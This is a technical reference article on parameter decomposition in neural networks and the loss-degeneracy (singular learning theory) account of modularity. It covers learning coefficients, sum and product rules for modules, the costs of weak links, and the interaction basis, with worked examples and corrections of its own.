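# Parameter decomposition and the loss-degeneracy account of modularity in neural networks

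## Degeneracy, the learning coefficient and parameter components

Parameter decomposition is a family of methods that write a trained neural network's weights as a sum of pieces, only a few of which the network needs for any one input. The weights, or parameters, are the many numbers that training adjusts to lower the loss, a score of how badly the network does on its training data. Nobody designs the resulting algorithm, and the field of mechanistic interpretability tries to work it out from the weights. That requires parts small enough to study more or less on their own. Parameter decomposition looks for these parts in the weights because the parts that the architecture offers, such as neurons and layers, often do several unrelated jobs at once.

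In *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues (2024) argued that networks made of weakly interacting parts tend to be more degenerate than others, meaning that more settings of their weights produce the same behaviour. If so, training should tend to find such networks, and the shape of the loss around a trained network should show where its parts lie. Most of the group worked at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation. Four of the eight authors later took a different approach with Lee Sharkey in the first paper on parameter decomposition, which appeared in January 2025.

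### Many weights, one function

A network's N weights are the coordinates of a point in an N-dimensional space called parameter space. The loss at each point defines the height of a landscape, and training moves the point downhill. Degeneracy means that the network behaves the same, or nearly the same, at many points near the trained one.

Transformers have some degeneracy regardless of what they learn. Their attention heads move information between positions in a text, using a value matrix W_V to read from one position and an output matrix W_O to write the result at another. Bushnaq and colleagues point out that these matrices affect the network's output only through their product W_O W_V. Replacing W_V with A W_V and W_O with W_O A⁻¹, for any invertible matrix A, leaves this product unchanged. A head with d internal dimensions therefore has d² directions in which its weights can move without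 affecting the output, or 4,096 directions for d = 64.

Researchers know about this kind and can work around it. Other degeneracy depends on what a particular network has learned. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, gives a simple case. If a column of one weight matrix is zero, the matching row of the matrix before it can take any value, because that row's output has no effect on later layers. Bushnaq and colleagues derive a broader case, in which the activations of a layer (the values it passes on) obey a linear relation on every training input. Each such relation frees as many directions in parameter space as the next layer has neurons. This sort of degeneracy carries information about a network's internal structure, which made it worth measuring.

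### Measuring degeneracy by volume

The measure comes from singular learning theory, a branch of statistics that Sumio Watanabe developed for models in which different parameters can give the same predictions. Let V(ε) be the volume of the region around the trained weights in which the loss lies less than ε above its minimum. As the tolerance ε shrinks, the region shrinks too, roughly as a power of ε. The exponent is the learning coefficient λ:

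λ = lim (ε → 0) of ε · d log V(ε) / dε

A low λ means that the volume shrinks slowly, so many nearly equivalent settings remain even at a strict tolerance. In full, V(ε) behaves like a constant times ε^λ (log 1/ε)^(m−1), where the whole number m is the multiplicity. Since a landscape can have many minima, one usually wants the exponent around one trained network. This is the local learning coefficient, which Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023) introduced in *The Local Learning Coefficient*. They also interpret it as roughly the number of extra bits needed to specify the weights when an already small tolerance is halved.

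For a quadratic loss, λ is half the number of parameters that affect the loss. With a single parameter and the loss w², the low-loss region runs from −√ε to √ε, so V = 2√ε and λ = 1/2. With the loss w₁² + w₂², the region is a disc of area πε, and λ = 1. More generally, if the loss is quadratic in k relevant parameters and flat in the other N − k, the region is an ellipsoid with radii proportional to √ε in the k relevant dimensions, and it fills whatever fixed range is allowed in the rest. Its volume grows as ε^(k/2), so λ = k/2. Steepness does not affect λ, since the volume for the loss a·w² is 2√(ε/a) and a changes only the constant factor. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (Urdshals, Lau and colleagues, 2025) makes the same point about the information needed to describe a network, where the leading term comes from degeneracy rather than curvature.

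*Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (2023) does such a count for a small network. A network is in superposition when it represents or computes more features than it has dimensions or neurons, where a feature is a variable such as "the text is in French". The toy model represents six features in two dimensions. One solution arranges five feature directions as a pentagon, and another arranges all six as a hexagon. The hexagon constrains three more parameters than the pentagon (two weights and a bias), and its λ is 3/2 higher, at 8.5 rather than 7. This report's own direct count also gives 8.5 for the hexagon. The model has 18 parameters, made up of twelve weights and six biases. Rotating the whole hexagon doesn't change the loss, which leaves one parameter free, and half of the remaining 17 is 8.5.

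Half the rank of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, is a lower bound on λ that doesn't require computing volumes, and Bushnaq and colleagues use it as one. The rank is the number of independent directions in which the loss curves quadratically, so the bound equals λ when the loss is quadratic in some directions and flat in the rest. It can be too low in other cases. For the loss w⁴, the second derivative at zero vanishes, so the rank is 0, as it would be if w were a free parameter, even though the loss rises slowly as w moves away from zero. The low-loss region runs from −ε^(1/4) to ε^(1/4), which gives λ = 1/4. The rank also misses how free directions constrain one another where the set of zero-loss points crosses itself.

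### From Bayesian learning to gradient descent

Why would a trained network have a low λ in the first place? Watanabe's answer concerns Bayesian learning, which does not pick one setting of the weights. It starts from a prior, a distribution over all settings, and reweights each according to how well it predicts the data. The outcome is another distribution, the posterior. To see how much of it lies near a given minimum w*, one computes the free energy of that neighbourhood, minus the logarithm of its (unnormalised) posterior weight. For n data points and average loss L_n,

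F_n ≈ n L_n(w*) + λ log n

A solution with lower free energy has a larger share of the posterior. The second term comes from the volume. After n data points, parameter settings whose loss exceeds the minimum by much more than 1/n have lost nearly all their weight. The remaining volume is about V(1/n), which shrinks as n^(−λ), and its negative logarithm is λ log n. If two solutions have equal loss, the more degenerate one therefore has a larger share of the posterior, by a factor that grows with n. At a million data points, a difference of 1 in λ makes that factor about a million, ignoring constants.

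But lower loss can outweigh greater degeneracy. In the toy model, the pentagon has a lower λ than the hexagon but a higher loss (0.06874 against 0.04819). Using these figures as the loss in the formula and dropping the smaller terms, this report calculates that the two free energies are equal at about 445 data points. The posterior puts more weight on the pentagon below that number and on the hexagon above it.

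The theorem mainly requires that the loss be an analytic function of the weights (one that equals its power series near every point) and that some setting of the weights reproduce the true data distribution exactly. Under these conditions, the expected error on new data is also about λ/n, so the Bayesian learner concentrates on the solutions that generalise best.

Nobody trains large networks this way. Stochastic gradient descent moves a single point in parameter space downhill on the loss, using a noisy estimate of the slope from a small batch of data at each step. The 2024 argument for modularity depends on the assumption that it too tends toward low λ. Levine calls the link between the two kinds of learning a central open question. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) likewise reports that researchers have verified the theory for Bayesian learning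 in small models, but that its relation to stagewise learning under gradient descent is conjectural.

There is reason to think the assumption is roughly right, because gradient descent with small steps and small batches resembles Langevin dynamics, a random walk biased toward lower loss that in the long run samples from a version of the Bayesian posterior. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) sets out the conditions for this resemblance, including batches far smaller than the dataset and gradient noise whose covariance varies slowly across parameter space. Real training runs may not meet these conditions, and they may end before reaching the long-run distribution.

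In *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials*, Larsson (2026) writes that "a priori there is little reason" to expect such methods to prefer singular solutions, but he finds a mechanism that might make them do so. When the noise is equally strong in every direction and the learning rate is very small, the walk stays on the set of zero-loss points. His candidate for the limiting motion drifts from less degenerate regions towards more degenerate ones, and the pull grows without bound near them. He does not prove that the walk converges to this limit. His method also needs an analytic loss, which rules out networks built on the ReLU function max(0, x), because it has a kink at zero. Much of the 2024 analysis rests on ReLU networks.

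The experiments support this account but don't settle it. Lau and colleagues found that raising the learning rate, reducing the batch size and increasing momentum each gave an image classifier with a lower estimated λ and higher test accuracy. Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers*, found that changes in estimated degeneracy during the training of two small transformers coincided with changes in internal structure and behaviour. They call this evidence suggestive, which seems right, because a correlation between λ and structure doesn't show whether volume steers training.

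### Behavioural loss and a finite tolerance

Even if the assumption holds, Bushnaq and colleagues could not use λ unchanged, for two reasons. First, the training loss is an average, so quite different functions can have the same loss. For example, two classifiers may each get 90 out of 100 images right, but not the same 90. A region of equal loss could contain both, which makes it the wrong region for studying how one particular network works. Second, the local learning coefficient is only well defined at a minimum of the loss, and the networks people want to interpret have often not reached one.

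Both troubles go away if one compares the network with itself. The behavioural loss of altered weights θ, relative to the trained weights θ*, is the average squared difference between their outputs over the n training inputs:

L_B(θ) = (1/n) Σ ‖f_θ(x) − f_θ*(x)‖²

The behavioural loss is zero at θ* by construction, so θ* is always a global minimum, even if training is unfinished. It is zero elsewhere only if every output on the training data is unchanged. This is a stricter condition than keeping the same average loss, so the learning coefficient of the behavioural loss is at least as high as that of the training loss. The squared difference is used for convenience. For a language model, whose outputs are probabilities, the paper suggests the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network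 at Random* (2025) later used that divergence in place of the loss for much the same reason, to measure local volume around networks far from any minimum. Zero behavioural loss guarantees unchanged outputs only on the training inputs, so weights that can vary freely there may matter on other data.

The remaining trouble is the limit ε → 0. It counts only exact degeneracy, whereas a real network, after finite training, is better thought of as an algorithm plus some noise. The authors mention a small transformer trained to add numbers modulo a fixed number, parts of which one can delete and *improve* its performance. A description of the algorithm should not have to account for those parts. So they keep the tolerance finite and define

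λ(ε) = ε · d log V(ε) / dε

without taking the limit. Twice this quantity, computed for the behavioural loss, is the effective parameter count at tolerance ε. In the quadratic-and-flat case that recovers k, the number of relevant parameters.

Their illustration has a single parameter and the loss L(w) = c²w² + w⁴ with c much smaller than 1. Let c = 0.1. Close to zero the quadratic term dominates, so the low-loss region reaches out to |w| ≈ √ε/c, V ≈ 2√ε/c and λ(ε) ≈ 1/2. Further out the quartic term takes over, V ≈ 2ε^(1/4) and λ(ε) ≈ 1/4. The two terms are equal where c²w² = w⁴, that is at w = c, and each is then c⁴. The change between the two regimes therefore happens around ε = c⁴ = 0.0001. The paper prints c^(1/4) instead, about 0.56, which is too large by a factor of more than 5,000. (It also prints c² where the small-ε volume should have c.) Solving L(w) = ε for w² and differentiating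 gives the exact curve, a derivation of the reference's own:

λ(ε) = 1/4 + 1 / (4 √(1 + 4ε/c⁴))

| Tolerance ε (c = 0.1) | λ(ε) | Effective parameter count |
|---|---|---|
| 0.000001 | 0.495 | 0.99 |
| 0.00001 | 0.461 | 0.92 |
| 0.0001 | 0.362 | 0.72 |
| 0.001 | 0.289 | 0.58 |
| 0.01 | 0.262 | 0.52 |
| 0.56 (printed crossover) | 0.252 | 0.50 |

The slip doesn't affect the argument, but it matters to anyone who wants to pick a tolerance from the formula, because at the printed value the transition is long over. The paper acknowledges that how to pick a tolerance is an open problem, and suggests choosing it to suit the question being studied. For example, with several networks trained on the same task from different random starts, the tolerance might be about as large as the variation among them.

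Lau and colleagues prove that the local learning coefficient stays the same under any smooth, invertible change of variables, but their proof concerns the limit as ε goes to zero. At a finite tolerance ε, such a change can stretch some parts of the region more than others and so alter λ(ε), which leaves the effective parameter count partly dependent on the choice of coordinates (again the reference's own observation).

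### Modules, components and the question

A module is a part of a network whose internal variables affect the rest of the network through few or weak connections. The clearest case is a network with two halves, each with its own inputs and outputs, and no weights between them. If a few weights connect the halves, they are still modules, but less cleanly separated. Bushnaq and colleagues reasoned that free directions in separate modules don't interfere with each other, so the network's degeneracy is at least the sum of its modules' degeneracies. A learning process biased toward low λ would then, other things being equal, be biased toward modular networks.

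A parameter component is a vector with one entry for each of the network's weights, and it belongs to a set of vectors that sum to those weights. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) introduced the idea in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*. They suppose that a network stores the fact that the sky is blue with a single mechanism, and contend that one vector in parameter space implements it, even if the mechanism involves neurons scattered over several layers. Changing the weights along that vector would change the output on inputs that call for the fact, while removing the vector would have no effect on other inputs. Several components can overlap in the same weights, and there can be more components than neurons, so the approach allows for superposition.

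Each vector of this kind takes as much memory as the network itself, so Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, work with subcomponents instead. A subcomponent is a rank-one piece of a single weight matrix (a column of numbers times a row of numbers), and several can later make up one component. By April 2026, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues had applied the method to a real but small language model, with four layers and 67 million parameters, in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*. They remark that a network without modularity could not be split into functional units at all. They use "modularity" to mean that distinct parts do different things on different inputs, and their definition does not require weak connections between the parts.

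Braun and colleagues describe their work as directly inspired by research on degeneracy. A component that can be removed on some inputs is a degenerate direction on those inputs. The older degeneracy argument ran into two difficulties. Degenerate directions in different parts of a network can interact, so that moving along one closes off another, and the learning coefficients of the parts then no longer add up to that of the whole. This raises the question of whether parameter decomposition has the same difficulties.

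## Why independent modules add their learning coefficients and interacting modules need not

Bushnaq and colleagues' 2024 case for modularity relies on the rule that if two parts of a network are independent, their learning coefficients add up to that of the whole. The proof is short and makes it easy to see where the rule fails.

### Sums and products of losses

Suppose that a network's parameters fall into two groups, θ₁ and θ₂, and that the loss is the sum of one term for each group, L = L₁(θ₁) + L₂(θ₂). One way to find λ is through the integral

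Z(n) = ∫ exp(−nL(θ)) dθ

over a bounded region around the minimum. Like the posterior weight in the previous section, Z(n) is roughly V(1/n) and shrinks as n^(−λ), apart from logarithmic factors. The exponential of a sum is a product, so the integral splits in two:

Z(n) = ∫ exp(−nL₁(θ₁)) dθ₁ × ∫ exp(−nL₂(θ₂)) dθ₂

The first factor shrinks as n^(−λ₁) and the second as n^(−λ₂). Their product shrinks as n^(−(λ₁ + λ₂)), so λ = λ₁ + λ₂. For the loss w₁² + w₂², each term has a learning coefficient of 1/2 and the sum is 1, which agrees with the area of the disc in the previous section.

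Watanabe's 2009 book, *Algebraic Geometry and Statistical Learning Theory*, gives the general form of these volumes and integrals. Algebraic geometers call λ the real log canonical threshold. Lin (2010), in *Ideal-Theoretic Strategies for Asymptotic Approximation of Marginal Likelihood Integrals*, builds on Watanabe's work to prove the sum rule by splitting the integral in this way. He also tracks the logarithms and finds that multiplicities m₁ and m₂ combine to m₁ + m₂ − 1. Lin states his rule for lists of functions, and his thresholds are twice the λ of the sum of their squares. Jaudon (2026), in *Real log canonical thresholds and real log canonical thresholds with signs*, derives the same rule geometrically, by comparing the dimensions of spaces of truncated curves.

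The sum rule depends on losses being non-negative, so they can't cancel and their sum is small only where both are small. Complex-valued functions can cancel. For them, according to *Which powers of holomorphic functions are integrable?* (2008), the threshold of a sum in separate variables is the sum of the two thresholds or 1, whichever is smaller. Jaudon gives the example x² + y² + z², whose threshold is 3/2 over the real numbers, matching the sum rule, and 1 over the complex numbers. Something similar happens in neural networks when two modules contribute to the same output and their errors cancel.

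At a finite tolerance, the volume-based coefficients add only approximately, because the tolerance limits the sum of the two groups' losses. For two copies of the loss c²w² + w⁴ from the previous section, at tolerance ε = c⁴, each copy has λ(ε) = 0.362. Adding these gives 0.724, but the actual value for the pair is 0.754 (the reference's own calculation). When one copy's loss takes up part of the tolerance, the other copy must stay within a smaller one, where its λ(ε) is higher. Coefficients defined from Z(n), as −d log Z/d log n, add exactly at every n.

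Now suppose that the loss is a product, L = L₁(θ₁) · L₂(θ₂). Lin uses a different integral here:

ζ(z) = ∫ L(θ)^(−z) dθ

This is finite for small z and first diverges at z = λ. For a product, it splits into ζ₁(z) · ζ₂(z), which diverges as soon as either factor does. So λ is the smaller of λ₁ and λ₂, and if the two are equal, their multiplicities add. This is because a product is zero wherever either factor is zero, so the network only has to satisfy whichever condition is easier to meet, and the other group of parameters can then take any values.

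### Two free directions that cross

Bushnaq and colleagues illustrate interacting free directions with the loss L(w₁, w₂) = w₁²w₂². At the point (0, 0), changing w₁ alone or w₂ alone leaves the loss at zero, so there are two free directions. But after moving to w₁ = 0.5, the loss is 0.25w₂², and w₂ is no longer free. The points of zero loss therefore form a cross along the two axes instead of filling the plane.

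Each factor has a coefficient of 1/2, so the product rule gives λ = 1/2 with multiplicity 2. The network has one effective parameter, but it would have none if the two directions were free independently of each other.

The Hessian has rank 0 at the origin, so counting parameters by its rank would give zero. Carroll (2023), in *DSLT 1. The RLCT Measures the Effective Dimension of Neural Networks*, objects in a similar case that an effective dimension of zero should mean the loss is zero everywhere, which it isn't.

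The same mistake is easy to make in more dimensions. *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* describes a network with 10 parameters in which two one-dimensional valleys of constant loss intersect. It puts the effective dimension at the intersection at 8, on the grounds that one can move in two directions without changing the loss. The simplest loss of that shape is a sum of eight squares plus w₁²w₂². The sum rule gives λ = 4 + 1/2, so the effective dimension, 2λ, is 9. It would be 8 if the loss were zero on the whole plane spanned by the two directions.

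A direct calculation of the area, again the reference's own, shows how slowly the limit sets in. Inside the square where both parameters lie between −1 and 1, the region with loss below ε has area √ε (4 + 2 log(1/ε)), using natural logarithms. Differentiating gives

λ(ε) = 1/2 − 1/(2 + log(1/ε))

The effective parameter count is 0.70 at ε = 0.01, 0.82 at ε = 0.0001 and still only 0.90 at ε = 0.00000001. It stays below its limit because the low-loss region bulges out at the centre of the cross. So at realistic tolerances, interacting free directions give a somewhat lower effective parameter count than the limit suggests.

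Bushnaq and colleagues mention that two free directions can also contribute a non-integer number of degrees of freedom between 1 and 2, but they don't give an example. One example is the loss w₁²w₂²(w₁² + w₂²), for which a formula in *Reading the log canonical threshold of a plane curve singularity* (2024) gives a complex threshold of 1/3. Jaudon shows that the real threshold is at least the complex one and at most the number of variables divided by the lowest degree in the function, here 2/6, so the real threshold is also 1/3. This loss has two-thirds of an effective parameter and 4/3 degrees of freedom, although its zero set is the same cross as before. λ therefore depends on how fast the loss rises around the zero-loss set as well as on the set's shape.

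### From free directions to modules

Bushnaq and colleagues apply these ideas to a network with two parallel modules, M₁ and M₂. Each module reads its own part of the input, x = (x₁, x₂), and the network's output is the two module outputs side by side, (M₁(x₁), M₂(x₂)). They assign every activation to one module or the other, which divides the parameters into three groups: θ₁ inside M₁, θ₂ inside M₂, and the link parameters θ₁↔₂, which control how activations in one module affect activations in the other.

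When all links between M₁ and M₂ are fixed at zero, the behavioural loss is L₁(θ₁) + L₂(θ₂), because the squared length of two vectors placed side by side is the sum of their squared lengths. By the sum rule, the network's degrees of freedom are then those of M₁ plus those of M₂. This holds only while the links stay at zero. If they can move, the loss gains another term that may depend on θ₁, θ₂ and the link parameters.

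Next they let M₁ influence M₂ through a few variables v₁, …, v_m, such as the activations of particular neurons. Some free directions of M₁ change these variables and make up for it before M₁'s own output. On its own, M₁ wouldn't be affected by such a change, but M₂ would now receive different inputs. Only the directions that leave every mediating variable alone are guaranteed not to interfere with M₂. To count those, the authors add a penalty to the loss of M₁:

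L₁,C(θ₁) = L₁(θ₁) + (1/n) Σᵢ Σₓ (vᵢ(θ₁*, x) − vᵢ(θ₁, x))²

This constrained loss is zero only if M₁ keeps both its output and its mediating variables unchanged on all n inputs. Its learning coefficient is at least as high as that of L₁, and any increase is supposed to reflect the complexity added by the interaction. According to the paper, when the links are fixed at their trained values, the network's effective parameter count is exactly twice the sum of the learning coefficients of L₁,C and L₂.

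That last step claims too much, as a network with four weights shows (the reference's own example). M₁ computes v = ax and outputs cv. M₂ receives wv through a link and outputs bwv. All four weights are 1 after training, and the inputs have an average square of 1. With w fixed at 1, the terms are:

- L₁,C = (ac − 1)² + (a − 1)², with two effective parameters
- L₂ = (b − 1)², with one effective parameter

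The formula therefore gives three. But the actual behavioural loss, (ac − 1)² + (ab − 1)², has only two, because doubling a and halving both b and c leaves both outputs unchanged. M₂ can compensate for a change in v, but the constrained loss does not allow this.

An inequality does hold in general. If a smooth module's inputs and weights change little, its output changes little, so near the trained weights the total loss is at most some constant times L₁,C + L₂. Lin includes a rule from Watanabe that a smaller loss can't have a higher learning coefficient. The constrained sum is therefore an upper limit on the effective parameter count for fixed links. The network has at least the degeneracy this limit implies, and may have more. This is a weakness in the modularity argument, because adding a link raises the limit but not necessarily the count. In the example, if M₂ instead took x directly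 as input through its own weights, the network would have two effective parameters, the same number as with the link.

### The cost of weak links

The analysis so far treats links as either present or absent. Because connections vary in strength in practice, the authors extend it by letting each mediating variable vᵢ reach M₂ through a single weight wᵢ. A small change in vᵢ then changes the loss in proportion to wᵢ² times the square of that change, so the loss stays below ε only if the average squared change in vᵢ is below roughly ε/wᵢ². A weak link therefore acts like a link of strength 1 at a looser tolerance, and the link has no effect once wᵢ falls to √ε or less.

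They then assume that the links act independently and that each would remove the same number γ̃ of degrees of freedom at full strength. A full-strength link multiplies the low-loss volume by about ε^(γ̃/2), and a weaker one by (ε/wᵢ²)^(γ̃/2). Writing the second factor as a power of ε gives the cost of link i:

γᵢ = γ̃ (1 − 2 log wᵢ / log ε)

The table shows this cost, as a fraction of γ̃, at two tolerances.

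| Link strength w | Cost at ε = 0.0001 | Cost at ε = 0.000001 | Tolerance above which the link has no effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.3 | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.09 |
| 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.01 |
| 0.03 | 0.24 | 0.49 | 0.0009 |
| 0.01 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.0001 |

At ε = 0.0001, two links of strength 0.1 contribute 0.5γ̃ each, together as much as a single link of strength 1. Each link contributes in proportion to the logarithm of the ratio of its strength to the threshold √ε = 0.01. That ratio is 10 for a link of strength 0.1 and 100 for a link of strength 1, and log 100 is twice log 10. Summing squared strengths would instead give 0.02 for the two weak links and 1 for the strong one. Several weak links between two modules can therefore matter more than one strong link, and Bushnaq and colleagues propose searching for modules by dividing the network to minimise the sum of these logarithms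 across module boundaries.

The equivalence depends on the tolerance ε. At ε = 0.000001, the two weaker links together contribute 1.33γ̃, more than a single link of strength 1. The authors describe the formula as a rough approximation, mainly because real constraints are rarely independent.

The fractional contribution also conflicts with the paper's definition of the effective parameter count (the reference's own observation). That count depends on the slope of log V against log ε for a network with fixed weights. The factor (ε/w²)^(γ̃/2) has slope γ̃/2 for any w, as long as ε is below w². A link of strength 0.1 therefore adds the full γ̃ to the count at ε = 0.0001, and adds nothing once ε passes 0.01. The fraction comes from writing w as ε^k and holding k constant, which makes the link weaken as the tolerance ε shrinks.

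Still, the fraction can be sensibly read as the average of the link's effect over all tolerances from ε to 1 on a logarithmic scale. With ε = 0.0001, a link of strength 0.1 matters at tolerances between 0.0001 and 0.01, which is two of the four powers of ten, so the fraction is 0.5. This average measures how much volume the link removes in total. Since the total volume determines a solution's share of the Bayesian posterior, the formula arguably suits the argument better than the definition it came from.

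### Modules that contribute to the same output

In the two-module network each module has its own outputs. Transformers don't work like that. Their attention heads and other blocks add their results to a common vector, the residual stream, and later layers read the total. Suppose, then, that the network's output is M₁ + M₂, and that altering the weights changes the two module outputs by δ₁ and δ₂. The behavioural loss becomes

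L_B = avg ‖δ₁ + δ₂‖² = avg ‖δ₁‖² + avg ‖δ₂‖² + 2 avg (δ₁ · δ₂)

where the averages run over the training inputs. The first two terms are L₁ and L₂. The third depends on both groups of parameters at once, so exp(−nL_B) no longer splits into two factors, and the proof of the sum rule fails even though no weight connects the modules. Bushnaq and colleagues don't meet this term, because placing the outputs side by side removes it. The analysis of it here is the reference's own.

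The cross term can lower λ below λ₁ + λ₂ but cannot raise it above that sum. Since ‖δ₁ + δ₂‖² is at most 2‖δ₁‖² + 2‖δ₂‖², the behavioural loss is at most twice L₁ + L₂, and by Lin's comparison rule its coefficient is at most λ₁ + λ₂. For example, if the modules are ax and bx, with the same input x, only the sum a + b affects the output, so λ = 1/2, whereas the modules' separate coefficients add to 1. The additional free direction raises a and lowers b by the same amount, so neither module has it on its own.

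Learning coefficients can fail to add even when the modules' inputs are independent. For example, a network might sum the outputs of two modules, a₁x₁ + b₁ and a₂x₂ + b₂, where x₁ and x₂ are independent with mean zero. Each module has two effective parameters, but the network has only three, because its output depends on the biases only through their sum.

For the integral to factorise exactly, the cross term has to vanish. This happens when the modules write to perpendicular directions, or when no training input makes both outputs change. The coefficients themselves add up under a weaker condition, namely that cancellation is never close to complete. Suppose the modules are ax₁ and bx₂, where the inputs have mean zero, unit variance and correlation ρ. With Δa and Δb for the changes in the weights, the loss is

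Δa² + Δb² + 2ρ Δa Δb

and λ = 1 for every ρ strictly between −1 and 1. Only at ρ = 1 or ρ = −1 does it drop to 1/2.

At a finite tolerance, the drop comes before the correlation is perfect. If the weights can range over about one unit, a correlation of 0.9999 is effectively perfect at ε = 0.0001, because moving the two weights in opposite directions raises the loss by only 0.0001 over that range. So for modules that share an output, the correlation the data produce between their effects can matter as much as the weights that connect them.

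### Does modularity lower the learning coefficient?

Bushnaq and colleagues claim only that modularity goes with a lower λ when all else is equal, and they call the argument heuristic. They say it would fail if modularity raised the effective parameter count in some other way, or if real networks had no modular solutions with low loss. The abstract of their 2024 ICML workshop version omits the modularity argument.

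Their analysis also does not count the link parameters. It compares networks whose links are fixed, but training can change the links, and each link may be an effective parameter. The authors acknowledge that they therefore cannot conclude that more separate modules reliably mean a lower effective parameter count.

A single linear layer shows how much the omission can matter (the example is this reference's own). The layer has two uncorrelated inputs of unit variance and two outputs, so it has four weights. If only the two diagonal weights are non-zero, the layer consists of two separate modules, and the sum rule gives λ = 1 when the links between them, the off-diagonal weights, are fixed at zero. Letting the two links vary adds two squared terms to the loss and raises λ to 2, the same value as for a layer with all four weights non-zero. The separate modules have no advantage in this case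 because a link at zero constrains the network as tightly as a link at any other value.

Bushnaq and colleagues write that they know of no compelling reason why non-modular networks should have an advantage that offsets this one. Reusing computations may be such an advantage. When two tasks need the same intermediate variable, a network can compute it once for both instead of once for each, which can take far fewer effective parameters.

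A small network makes the comparison concrete, and the sum and product rules are enough to analyse it (again the reference's own example). It has ten uncorrelated inputs and two hidden units, h₁ = a·x and h₂ = b·x, where a and b are lists of ten weights. The first output is c₁₁h₁ + c₁₂h₂ and the second is tanh(c₂₁h₁ + c₂₂h₂), which makes 24 weights in all. After training, the outputs are u and tanh(u), where u = r·x is the variable that both tasks need. The behavioural loss depends on the weights only through two combinations,

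p = c₁₁a + c₁₂b and q = c₂₁a + c₂₂b

and it is zero when both equal r.

In the modular solution, h₁ serves only the first output and h₂ only the second, with a = b = r. Small changes in a and b can move the twenty entries of p and q in any direction, and each entry affects the loss separately. The other four weights add no effective parameters, since changes in a and b can offset any small change in them. The network therefore has 20 effective parameters and λ = 10.

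In the shared solution, h₁ feeds both outputs and h₂ is disconnected, with its incoming and outgoing weights at zero. Keeping p equal to r takes ten effective parameters. Once p equals r, q can be written as sp + kb, where s = c₂₁/c₁₁ and k = c₂₂ − s·c₁₂. The part of q along r takes one more parameter. In the nine directions perpendicular to r, the error is k times the corresponding part of b, and its square is a product like the one in the cross example. By the product rule, its coefficient is the smaller of 1/2 and 9/2, so these nine directions together take only one effective parameter. The total is 10 + 1 + 1 = 12, so λ = 6.

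Both solutions compute the same function with the same architecture, so they compete in the same loss landscape. At a million data points, a difference of 4 in λ favours the shared solution by a factor of about 10²⁴, ignoring constants. A path of zero loss also connects the two solutions. Starting from the modular solution, one can lower c₂₂ from 1 to 0 while raising c₂₁ from 0 to 1. The outputs never change because h₁ and h₂ are equal. At the end of the path, h₁ feeds both outputs and the count has dropped to 12. A learning process that favours low λ would therefore tend to merge these two modules.

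How damaging this is depends on what counts as a module. The shared network is no longer divided by task, but one part of it computes u and passes on only that variable, which fits the definition of a module quite well. In their analysis of linearly dependent activations, Bushnaq and colleagues observe that the fewer variables a network has in total, the lower its effective parameter count. This favours reusing variables, which is hard to reconcile with the prediction that separate modules are favoured, unless the tasks have nothing to share.

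Published discussion has mostly concerned other parts of the work. In a summary of it, Apollo Research calls the measure for finding modules preliminary. A reader commenting on that summary sees a possible tension with superposition, because the best description of the weights would need fewer elements than the network has dimensions, while the best description of the activations would need more. The commenter thinks both can be true, but only if the network has a special and perhaps fragile relationship to its data. In the same summary, Apollo Research says it deliberately left superposition out of the interaction basis, the method it developed from this theory, to start with the simplest version. LOGML's *Symmetry, degeneracy and effective dimensions of neural networks*, an undated project proposal from a summer school on geometry and machine learning, lists the connection between local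 learning coefficients and emergent modularity as an open question.

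## Methods that look for modules in the loss landscape itself

Whether or not training favours modular networks, degeneracy is a practical reason to change how a network is described before studying it. If many directions in parameter space have no effect on behaviour, leaving them out of the description should make the remaining structure easier to see. Bushnaq and colleagues based their 2024 method, the interaction basis, on this idea. Later methods examine the loss landscape one input at a time or measure the degeneracy of a single part of the network. Some of these methods divide the network into parts, while others need a researcher to choose the parts first.

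### Three sources of degeneracy

A weight from neuron j to neuron i in the next layer multiplies the activation of j and adds the result to i's total input. The gradient of the network's output with respect to that weight is therefore the activation of j times the gradient of the output with respect to i's total input. The Hessian of the behavioural loss consists of averages of products of such gradients. So if either the activations in one layer or the gradients with respect to the next layer's total inputs satisfy the same linear relation on every training input, the Hessian is zero in some directions.

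The opening section covered the first source, dependent activations. To include approximate relations, Bushnaq and colleagues count a direction in activation space as unused if its root-mean-square activation is below √ε, which is 0.01 for a tolerance of ε = 0.0001. Inputs outside the training data might still activate that direction, but they argue that weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, pushes the weights that read from unused directions towards zero.

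Gradients can also depend on one another. If some combination of a layer's inputs never affects the output, changing the weights that feed this combination has no effect on the loss that appears in the Hessian. This source of degeneracy is less reliable than the first, because higher-order terms in the loss can make such a change matter.

The third source involves ReLU neurons that fire together. If several neurons in a layer are active on exactly the same training inputs, they act as a linear map on those inputs, so one can mix their incoming weights and undo the mixing in their outgoing weights. A block of s synchronised neurons has s² free directions of this kind if their incoming weights are linearly independent. Ten neurons with ten different firing patterns have ten free directions, since one can always rescale a ReLU neuron. Two blocks of five have 50, and a single block of ten has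 100. Attention heads with identical attention patterns have a similar freedom.

The paper shows how to rewrite a ReLU network with dependent activations or synchronised neurons so that each lost effective parameter removes at least one interaction between adjacent layers. This procedure is hard to extend to approximate relations. The interaction basis is meant to be more practical, but it covers only dependent activations and dependent gradients, not synchronised neurons.

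### The interaction basis

The full Hessian of a large network has one row and one column for every weight, which is far too many to work with. Bushnaq and colleagues simplify it with two assumptions: that the activations and gradients in a layer vary independently, and that each eigenvector of the Hessian lies mostly within one layer. The entry for two weights in the same layer, one from j to i and the other from j′ to i′, then becomes

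H(ij, i′j′) ≈ G(j, j′) · K(i, i′)

and entries for weights in different layers become zero. Here G holds the average products of activations, and K the average products of gradients. James Martens and Roger Grosse had developed this approximation, known as K-FAC, as a cheap substitute for the full matrix.

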